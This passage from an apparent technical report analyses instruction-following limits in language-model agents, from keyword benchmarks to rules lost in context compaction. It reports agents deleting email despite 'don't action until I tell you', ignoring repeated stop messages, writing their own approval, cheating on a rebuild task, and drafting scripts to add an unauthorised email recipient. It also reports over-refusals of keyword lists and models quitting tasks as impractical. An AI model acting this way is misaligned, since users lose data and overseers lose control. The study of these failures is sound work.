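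The ranking method also affects whose account of an event the model receives. Suppose engineers reported a leak at a factory as "loss of containment", while managers wrote about "an odour in the hall". If a manager asks about the odour, a word index will rank the managers' memos higher, and the model may conclude that the incident was minor. An embedding index is more likely to connect the two phrases, but it can fill all 20 places with versions of a single memo. In both cases, the model can summarise its sources accurately and still give a one-sided account of the leak.

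A retrieval system may almost never return some documents. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes hidden documents, whose vectors can't be the nearest match to any query. This can't happen when all vectors have equal length, as they do in nearly all leading embedding models, because a document would always rank first for a query with the same vector. But a document is just as hard to find if no question that people actually ask produces a vector close to its own.

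Agents leave a better record because their logs show which terms they searched for and which lines they read. An auditor could see that an agent searched for "odour" and never for "containment", but would have to know the second term to notice its absence.

The software has to enforce access rights at this step too, and it should do so before ranking the passages. Suppose that 15 of the 20 best passages come from files the employee may not open. If the software ranks first and filters afterwards, only five passages reach the model, even though there may be permitted ones at rank 21 and below. If it filters first, all 20 places go to passages the employee may read. An agent that searches files directly should likewise run with the employee's permissions, not an administrator's. In a recursive language model, the software has to filter the text before loading it into the variable, because the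 code can read everything there.

When the prompt includes only documents the employee may open, two employees can ask the same question and get different answers, each with correct citations. It is safer to tell employees only that the answer covers the documents they may open than to list the documents left out. A list would help them judge an answer that says something doesn't exist, but a title such as "Planned redundancies, Leeds office" would itself reveal confidential information.

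## How many instructions a model can follow, and for how long

A model can break an instruction that is still in its context window. An operator's system prompt may contain hundreds of rules, and a user may add a standing rule such as "delete nothing until I confirm". A model is more likely to break these rules when there are many of them, when they came much earlier in the conversation, or when the user spreads a request over several messages.

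### The chance of keeping every rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model keeps any one rule in an answer. If the outcomes for different rules are independent, the probability that it keeps all *n* of them is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ kept}) = p^n$$

A model that follows each rule 99% of the time will follow all the rules in a set of 100 in only 37% of its answers, compared with 90% if it follows each rule 99.9% of the time. The 20,000-token system prompt in the earlier worked budget could hold about 400 rules of 50 tokens each. If all 400 applied to every answer, the model would follow them all in 2% of its answers at 99% per rule, and in 67% at 99.9%.

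When some rules are much harder than others, the probability of following all of them is the product of the separate rates, assuming independence. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, supplied a title 100% of the time, included required keywords 98% of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95% of the time. Under that assumption, it would follow all three rules in 93% of answers. Adding a rule on the number of sentences (73%) and one on the number of characters (81%) lowers that to 55%. A few hard rules can therefore reduce the rate more than dozens of easy ones.

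### From 500 keywords to 5,000

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 20 models on IFScale, the best-known test with long lists of rules. The model must write a business report, and each rule requires it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The number of rules rises from 10 to 500, with five reports at each step. The table shows the share of required words that appeared in the reports.

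| Model (% of rules kept) | 10 rules | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Grok 3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

These figures are averages per rule, and models follow every rule in a report much less often. At 98.4% per rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro would include all 100 words in about 20% of its reports if the misses were independent.

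When models made errors, they either used a related word, such as "accountable" for "accountability", or left the word out. As the lists grew, most errors were omissions, and with 500 rules Llama 4 Scout omitted 35 words for each one it altered. Most models also missed more words from the end of the list than from the beginning, especially with 150 to 200 rules. With 500 rules this difference had mostly disappeared, because the models were missing words throughout the list.

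In 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeated the test on newer models. Its article *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that the models did so well with 500 words that the testers had to build a list of 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when 5,000 were required, despite a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000.

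The newer models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude refused many requests because the longer lists were more likely to contain words that together looked dangerous. The testers removed those words and retried.

This is a large improvement, but a model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50. Required keywords are also an unusually easy kind of rule, because each needs to appear only once and the model can work through the list.

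### Rules that need tracking

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on lists of 1 to 12 rules. The rules came from 36 types, such as avoiding a word, writing an exact number of paragraphs and making each sentence longer than the last. Software checked every answer. GPT-5.5, again the best model, followed all the rules in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

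The same model can therefore handle thousands of keywords and struggle with seven mixed rules. Across all models, the rule against using a particular word had a success rate of 98% when it was the only rule and 90% on average over all list lengths. The success rate for the rule on the number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. A model can avoid a word simply by choosing another one, but it has to structure the whole answer to meet an exact paragraph count.

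The results also show that *p* doesn't stay constant as *n* grows. Averaged over all models, Vasileva's success rate per rule closely follows

$$p(n) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,n-1}$$

which gives 72% for one rule and 41% for eight. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a similar decline with short essays and up to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 kept all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules. If its success rate per rule had stayed the same, it would have managed this in 77% of essays with 40 rules and 60% with 80. The actual figures were 24% and zero. Fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is awkward in itself, so part of this fall may come from crowding.

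### When rules fail together

Vasileva found that most failures were nearly independent. The correlation between failures on two rules averaged 0.07. The exceptions mostly involved rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule that sets the number and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word.

Even so, putting an average *p* into the formula is a mistake. At 41% per rule, a model should keep all eight rules less than 0.1% of the time, but the models did so in 5.7% of cases, probably because the average mixes strong and weak models. If one model keeps each rule 80% of the time and another only 2%, their average is 41%, but the stronger model keeps all eight rules 17% of the time.

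Independence fails more seriously when rules conflict. Vasileva's software removed combinations that no answer could satisfy, but people who write system prompts may never check for them. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined rules at random without such a filter. In one case, GPT-5-mini broke four rules by obeying another that required it to answer in JSON, a data format. The broken rules included one requiring a heading and one requiring only lower-case text.

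The three models followed about 96% of rules when given a single rule, and between 20% and 60% when given 20. Some of that loss was unavoidable because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of rules contradict each other, and a random list of 20 of the 22 rules contains about 12 of those pairs. Anand and Chattaraj also report that about 12% of the compatible pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, although their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% suggests that the true share is somewhat lower.

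### Prohibitions and duties over 25 turns

A model has to follow a standing rule at every step of a job. If it has a 99.9% chance of following "delete nothing until I confirm" at each tool call, it has an 85% chance of following the rule through 164 calls. This assumes the model is as reliable at the last call as at the first.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this assumption on 12 models in 4,416 simulated sessions. In each session, an agent investigated a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were duties, such as including the incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. From turn 6, the user only asked the agent to continue. Sessions ran to one of six lengths and ended with a request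 for a detailed report, which software checked against the rules.

These are the results for Mistral Large 3, with 30 sessions at each depth:

| Rule (% of reports that kept it) | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit mark | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
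| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| No headings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| No "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The model kept performing the required actions but began to violate some of the prohibitions. This happened within about 35,000 tokens, far below the context limit of any current frontier model.

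Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following duties, which is a broader claim than the data support. Only four models have results for each rule, and most of the decline comes from one rule, the ban on bullet points. Qwen 3.5 kept that rule in 60% of reports at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but it kept every other prohibition at least 90% of the time. It added the audit mark, one of the duties, in fewer than half of its reports at every turn measured. Nemotron's results moved up and down without a clear trend, and Gemma 4 31B kept all the rules almost perfectly.

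Vasileva's results also suggest that models aren't generally weak at following prohibitions, since the ban on a single word was among the most durable of the 36 types. When given conflicting instructions to avoid digits and to provide numbers that add up to a given total, the models avoided digits 91% of the time and never produced the required total. A better explanation may be that models break prohibitions against things they do by habit. Many models use bullet points in reports unless told otherwise, but they can easily avoid the word "however".

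### Why a prohibition may weaken

Gamage's main explanation is attention dilution. The policy file stays at turn 2 while the conversation grows, so it receives a smaller share of the model's attention. The model's own recent answers reinforce a requirement such as "begin with STATUS:", because each one provides another example to copy. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such example.

But another comparison in the same experiment doesn't fit well with dilution. In some sessions, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of tool definitions. At turn 5, Mistral's success rate on bullet points was 50% with the extra text and 73% without it, but from turn 10 onwards the extra text made almost no difference. If length were the main cause, the longer sessions should have remained worse. Imitation could explain the pattern, because a model that has used bullet points once will have them in its history and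 may use them again. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these causes.

Prohibitions also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose a report has 40 lines and the model starts any given line with a bullet 1% of the time. If the lines are independent, it keeps the ban in

$$0.99^{40} \approx 67\%$$

of reports. A model that mentions the incident number in any given line only 10% of the time still includes it somewhere in 98.5% of reports. The ban has to hold in every line, whereas a single mention satisfies the duty. Reports written later in a session may also be longer, since there is more to describe, and Gamage didn't adjust for length.

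An older experiment, reported in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025), found little forgetting. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules, followed by up to 200 turns that each contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text. The models retained the facts and rules far better than the researchers expected. However, at each turn the models had to summarise the session or answer a question about the original facts, so they probably kept restating the material in their own answers, keeping it near the end of the prompt.

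### Noticing a broken prohibition

A skipped step is easier to find in an agent's log than a forbidden action. If an agent is told to run the tests after every edit and doesn't, a reviewer can find the omission by checking what follows each edit. But a deletion that violates "delete nothing until I confirm" may be one command among hundreds, and the reviewer has to check them all to find it.

A model can also lose track of a prohibition long before it breaks it. Suppose a model is told not to delete files, and nothing in the first 50 steps calls for a deletion. The log looks the same whether or not the model is still following the rule. If it isn't, the user finds out at step 51, after the files are gone. When a model neglects something it was told to do, the user can usually tell the first time the instruction applies, and can often still have the work done.

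Compliance with one instruction can therefore mislead an operator about the others. At turn 13 in Gamage's sessions, Mistral included the incident number in every report but broke the rule against bullet points in 63% of them. An operator who monitored only the incident number would have seen no problem. Simple prohibitions are easy for software to check, as they were in this experiment. Software could also block deletions, so that the safety of the user's files wouldn't depend on the model continuing to follow an instruction.

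### Requests spread over several messages

Models also lose track of instructions in very short conversations. The Microsoft and Salesforce experiment with split prompts, mentioned earlier, comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). A follow-up test in the same paper split 31 requests into two to eight parts and sent them one at a time. Both models tested did worse even with only two parts.

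The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than before, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. A user who tries once may therefore get a good answer and conclude there is no problem. The models' tendency to answer too early is a better explanation than distance, which can't be the main cause when the whole conversation has two messages. For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts customer records and then add that it must not change the original file. If the model has already written a program that overwrites the file, it has to undo a basic choice, but it may only patch the program.

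It is uncertain how much of this weakness remains in current models. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost the original request or its constraints. It claims that GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements without dropping the broader task and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. Both behaviors would help, but OpenAI gives no figures for either. Correcting a model mid-task also differs from the experiment, because the model being corrected has already received a complete request.

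Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous messages. If a user first writes "delete nothing until I confirm" and later writes "go ahead and tidy up the folder", it is unclear whether the second message counts as confirmation. Even a model that recalled both messages perfectly would have to interpret them, and it should ask before deleting anything because deletion is hard to reverse.

### Competition from tool definitions

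System prompts and tool definitions may fill only a small part of a million-token window, but they still compete with the task for the model's attention. Tool definitions contain many conditions and requirements, such as when to call a tool and which details to supply. Because they look like instructions, they distract the model more than plainly irrelevant text does.

Gamage tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B by adding one of two sets of 20 tool definitions. One set described cloud-management tools that an engineer might use for this kind of fault, and the other, which was somewhat longer, described neutral monitoring tools. With the cloud tools, the share of reports that broke at least one rule rose by 13 points for Gemini and 7 points for Llama. With the neutral tools, it rose about a third as much for Gemini and not at all for Llama, so the content of the definitions seems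 to matter more than their length. The comparison covers only two models, and by turn 25 the cloud tools no longer made either worse.

Rules also use up resources the model needs for the task. In IFScale, OpenAI's o4-mini took 12 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and more than seven minutes with 250. Most models still wrote coherent reports under hundreds of rules, but reports by o3 and o4-mini became noticeably less coherent.

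### Repeating the rules

The simplest remedy is to repeat important rules close to where they apply. Gamage recommends repeating them before a model's success rate on the hardest prohibition falls to 50%, which happened at about turn 7 for Qwen and turn 10 or 11 for Mistral. Gamage says this restores compliance, but the experiment did not test it.

The suggested intervals also look too long. A rule that protects files should be repeated well before the model breaks it half the time. The figure for Qwen also comes from sessions without the extra tools, and with those tools Qwen followed the rule against bullet points in only 10% of reports at turn 5, three turns after reading it.

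Some indirect evidence suggests that repeating instructions helps. Ma and Liu's models retained rules that came up repeatedly in the conversation, and in the work by Du and colleagues described earlier, models did somewhat better on long inputs when they first recited the relevant passages. The number of tokens needed depends on how much the operator repeats. Adding a 2,000-token list of rules before each of 164 tool calls would take 328,000 tokens, or 40% of the space available in the worked budget. Repeating only a 20-token rule about deletions would take about 3,300 tokens.

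### Loading rules only when they apply

An operator can also keep rules in separate files and load each file only when it is needed. If only 10 of 100 rules matter at a given step, a model that follows each rule 99% of the time follows all ten 90% of the time, compared with 37% for the full hundred. This comparison assumes that the other 90 rules would have affected the answer if they had been loaded.

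The difficulty is knowing when a rule applies. If the software finds each of the ten relevant rules 98% of the time, the chance that the model receives and keeps them all is

$$(0.98 \times 0.99)^{10} \approx 74\%$$

That is still better than 37%, but worse than supplying the ten rules by hand. The method suits rules tied to a recognisable task, such as how to format an invoice. It works poorly for a ban on deletions, because the agent may delete a file as a minor part of another task, and nothing then prompts the software to load the rule. Such rules should stay in the prompt throughout.

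Arize argues that operators now have much less need to split up long instruction files, because models can follow thousands of instructions at once. But its evidence comes entirely from instructions to include required keywords. Vasileva's results suggest that even seven rules can be too many when they shape the whole answer.

### Shortening and rewriting the list

If a model has a 99% chance of following each rule, cutting a list from 100 rules to 50 raises its chance of following them all from 37% to 61%. Removing rules that are hard to follow or that contradict others should help more. Operators usually can't drop a rule just because it is difficult, but they can remove duplicates and decide in advance which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

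Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do part of this work, grouping the rules by type, merging those that overlapped and adding a note where two conflicted. For lists of 8 to 20 rules, the share of rules followed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rise for Sonnet itself. Reordering the rules alone barely helped the weaker models, so the benefit seems to come from the rewriting. Even with the rewritten rules, GPT-5-mini broke about two thirds of those in the longest lists, though some were impossible to satisfy together.

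Layout matters less than people tend to assume. Eliav compared bullet lists, plain text, prose and tables, and found that no format was reliably best. Vasileva found that asking a model to plan before writing made no difference. Letting the model correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, helped it handle only one or two more rules. Operators gain more from using a model that follows each rule more reliably than from these techniques.

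### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Typically, the operator's system prompt outranks the user's messages, and both outrank text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. The model can use this ranking to decide which instruction to follow when two conflict, and the ranking makes it harder for a stranger to take control of an agent by hiding commands in a document.

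Such a ranking may have affected Gamage's results. According to the policy file, no later user instruction could override its rules, but the agent received the file as a tool result, the lowest-priority source. The user had asked the agent to acknowledge the rules, which gave them some of the user's authority, but the agent might have followed them for longer if they had been in the system prompt.

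However, putting rules in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. When Eliav moved a list of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, two models followed more of them, two followed fewer, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Those rules didn't conflict with any lower-ranked instruction, so the ranking didn't apply. A model can use the ranking to decide that the operator's ban on deletions outranks a command in a downloaded file, but it still has to take the ban into account when it is about to delete something.

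## What is lost when the history is summarised

When compaction replaces the history with a summary, it can remove a standing rule altogether. This differs from a model neglecting a rule that is still in its context window, since the model may still follow that rule later. A long job often involves many compactions, and every summary has to include the rule.

### How compaction works

OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, works in a typical way. After every turn it compares the length of the history with a budget. If the history *H* has ℓ(*H*) tokens and the window holds *L*, compaction starts when

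$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha L$$

According to Salle and colleagues, harnesses usually set α between 0.90 and 0.95, so an agent with a million-token window uses 900,000 to 950,000 tokens before the harness summarises the history.

The harness then prompts the model to write a summary. Under OpenCode's prompt, the summary should cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, and the reasons for important decisions. It should also include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two other prompts. Anthropic's standard prompt is a general request for anything that would help the agent continue. The Pi prompt, which the personal agent OpenClaw uses, has a fixed section for constraints and preferences.

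Finally, the harness starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the current files word for word. The rest of the history, including the user's first message, disappears from the window.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, summarisers reduced histories of 100,000 tokens to about 350 to 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were almost the same length, so in a long session rules have to share the same space with far more material. On one set of agent sessions, the better summarisers kept around 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens but no more than 36% at 100,000.

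### Dropping turns and clearing tool outputs

Harnesses have other ways to make room, and each treats a rule from the user's first message differently.

| Method | What stays in the window | The user's first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drop old turns | The latest turns, word for word | Deleted |
| Keep both ends | The first turn and the latest ones | Kept |
| Clear tool outputs | All messages and the latest tool outputs | Kept |
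| Summarise | System prompt, summary, sometimes the latest turns | Kept only if the summary includes it |

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared three of these methods. Agents broke a rule in 38% of sessions when the harness dropped the oldest turns, in 26% when it summarised them, and in none when it kept both ends of the history. But keeping the first turn doesn't protect a rule that the user adds an hour later.

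In Salle and colleagues' version of tool clearing, the harness keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool outputs and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. Clearing leaves the user's messages and the record of tool calls in place, and these keep accumulating, so the harness still has to summarise eventually. Clearing would also erase a rule that arrived through a tool, as the policy file did in Gamage's experiment.

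### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had OpenClaw go through her email. She recalls asking it to suggest what to archive or delete, and adding "don't action until I tell you to" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). It started deleting anyway. A screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes while the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

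Fortune (2026) reports that the same workflow had worked well in a test inbox for weeks, and that Yue called trusting it a "rookie mistake". Fortune writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to her. It is plausible, but the screenshot contains only the agent's commands and her messages, so nobody can check whether the summary omitted the instruction.

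Her explanation also covers only the start of the incident. The deletions had already begun when she sent the messages telling the agent to stop, so the same compaction can't have removed those messages. Either the harness didn't pass them to the model in time or the model didn't follow them.

### The same task, run 100 times

Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of the incident. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness used OpenClaw's summarising prompt to compact the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then wrote messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

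The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted at least one email after compaction in 30 of them. The number fell to 13 when the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction.

The summary contained the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam email. Distortions like this may explain why repeating the rule didn't always help. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own approval, and in another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same turn.

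The 100 sessions are weaker evidence than they seem. Wang and colleagues ran the first part of the task 20 times and continued each run with five different phrases, so the zero result before compaction comes from only 20 separate runs. They also had no comparison group that ran equally long without compaction, and an agent that has read most of an inbox may be more likely to start deleting emails, regardless of what its prompt contains. The gap between 8% and 37% is better evidence that the missing rule mattered.

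### How often a summary keeps a rule

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 rules at the start of each history, using histories from three kinds of session. The rules included drafting emails but letting the user send them, always searching the web before answering, and using metric units. A second model judged whether the summary still contained the rule.

| Method (% of rules kept) | Agent with tools | Research | Chat |
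|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Across all the methods, summaries kept 17% of the rules on average, but the share varied widely. The same model with the same prompt kept 98% of rules in research sessions and 7% in chats. The Pi prompt, which has a section for constraints, usually worked better than Anthropic's but did worse on chats. GPT-5.4 mini's histories were longer, at 220,000 tokens, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

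A smaller test with six of the rules separates deletion from neglect. Here gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools:

| What the model received | Followed the rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the rule | 27.8 |
| Full history, with the rule at the start | 73.4 |
| Summary of the history that had contained the rule | 31.8 |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7 |

With the full history in context, the model failed to follow a rule in about a quarter of cases, even though the rule was still there. With only the summary, it followed the rule little more often than if it had never been given one. But it almost always complied when the rule came after a short summary, so compaction can improve instruction-following if the harness puts the rules back afterwards.

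### Local rules and trained norms

Chen tested what agents do when they are asked, after compaction, to break a rule. In each session the agent received one rule, did some ordinary work and was then asked to do something the rule forbade. Software checked whether its final tool call broke the rule. Five of the nine rules were local, such as emailing nobody outside the company or buying nothing above $100. The other four were norms that models also learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

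All seven models kept every rule while it was in view. After one compaction they broke it in 30% of sessions:

| Model (% of sessions with a violation) | Rule in view | After compaction | Rule never stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 59 | 37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 59 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 41 | 56 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0 | 30 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 4 | 63 |
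| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| All seven | 0 | 30 | 47 |

Chen infers from the DeepSeek row that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But each cell has only 27 sessions, so the difference between 37% and 59% could be due to chance.

After compaction, violations of local rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of trained norms rose by six. Training puts the norms into the model's weights, which compaction doesn't change, but a local rule such as a $100 spending limit exists only in the prompt. In a safety test after compaction, an agent could therefore refuse to disclose private data even if it has lost every rule its operator wrote.

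Where the harness puts a rule also affects how often models violate it. For three models and the five local rules, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool output. This protection depends on the harness, and users usually can't write to the system message.

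### Whether the summary or the agent is at fault

For five of the models, Chen also checked whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. In some of these sessions the agent read hostile text, which can also cause a summary to omit a rule.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that the omission caused the violations, because the two groups of sessions may differ in other ways. Chen therefore edited the summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from the summary and never broke it when Chen restored it.

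Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue from it. These are the violation rates for the local rules, with 15 sessions in each cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record evidently came from its summaries, since it broke the rule about half the time when another model wrote them. But the agent made a large difference when DeepSeek wrote the summaries, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser causes the failure and the agent doesn't. Still, an operator who has a cheaper model write the summaries may be changing how well the main agent follows its rules.

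The 30% depends on how much the harness compresses the history. Chen deliberately forced short summaries, and violations rose from 7% with a 300-word limit to 28% with a 15-word limit. The summaries in the experiments by Wang and colleagues were mostly at least as long as Chen's most generous limit, though they had to cover much longer histories. The loss also appeared in existing software. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM in 70%.

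### Scores that hold while rules vanish

Chen's sessions were short and artificial. Salle and colleagues gave agents jobs that can take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They set the harness to compact the history at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed across thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that had enough compactions to judge, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

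The program-building task had three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no using the internet, and the implementation had to be original. Averaged over the three models, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though OpenCode's prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints.

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
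|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that drops out rarely comes back. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules. If each later summary had independently kept rules at the same rate, under 3% would have been left after ten, but the tenth summaries kept 36%. A rule that survives once is evidently more likely to survive again, partly because some models are much better at keeping rules. The averages for late summaries also come mostly from the two GPT models, which compact more often than Claude and drop more rules, so the mix of models accounts for part of the apparent rise in survival.

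Benchmark scores can stay high after the history is summarised because the agent's work is on disk. If a summary leaves out how a function behaves, the agent can open the file and look, but no file contains an instruction like "don't use the internet". An operator who judges a harness by its benchmark scores would therefore not notice that such instructions had been lost.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated. It dropped only 6% of requirements for the product, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent may touch. A second, stricter judging model counted 24.5% of constraints as dropped overall, and product requirements were again dropped least often.

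### From a lost rule to a broken one

An agent doesn't always break a rule that has dropped out of its context, and it sometimes breaks one that is still there. Salle and colleagues write that cheating on the program-building task began before the first compaction, so compaction can't explain it. Their counts support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, where 10 of 12 offending runs broke a rule before any compaction, typically within about the first 30 steps. Only 1 of 11 offending runs did so for GPT-5.4, and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

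In most of the GPT runs, the agent first cheated after a summary that lacked the relevant rule. But nearly all of these models' summaries lacked rules, so this would have happened even if the omissions had no effect. A better test compares stretches of work that followed summaries with and without a given rule. Agents broke a missing rule in 0.6% of stretches and a retained one in 0.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 retained ones (19%), which is also inconclusive.

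Chen found a far larger gap, 38% against zero, because every session ended with a request to do the forbidden thing. In ordinary work the occasion may never arise. The share of rules that agents break because of one compaction is roughly

$$P(\text{dropped}) \times P(\text{comes up}) \times \big[P(\text{broken} \mid \text{dropped}) - P(\text{broken} \mid \text{kept})\big]$$

In the coding sessions, summaries dropped 19% of constraints, about half of those came up again, and the difference in violations was 10 points. That makes

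$$0.19 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 \approx 1\%$$

or one extra violation per hundred constraints. The true figure could be zero or several times higher, given the small counts. It is also an average over constraints of very different importance. One lost rule about deletions can do more harm than dozens about code style.

*AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes a report from OpenAI, dated 17 October 2026, about one of its own agents. After its context was reset in the middle of a task, the agent "pursued an unrelated malicious email task" and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email. It never ran the scripts or sent an email. The report establishes that the behaviour followed the reset in one case, but doesn't explain where the email task came from. A reset can also discard the history without summarising it, so this case may not have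 involved compaction.

### Why one team found 17% and another 81%

The two averages describe different summarisers, histories and rules.

The choice of summariser makes the biggest difference. The 17% is the mean of 24 results, six of which come from methods that don't write a summary. The open models that wrote summaries kept 9% of rules on average, and GPT-5.4 mini kept 50%. The sessions behind the 81% came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the program-building task, summaries kept an average of 83% of the rules for Claude Opus 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex, so changing the model alone can move the figure across almost the whole range.

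Some of the histories in the lower estimate were artificial, but this can't be the main reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues filled 100,000 tokens of chat by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last. The research sessions at 100,000 tokens were natural, however, and gpt-oss-120b still kept at most 20% of the rules in them. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

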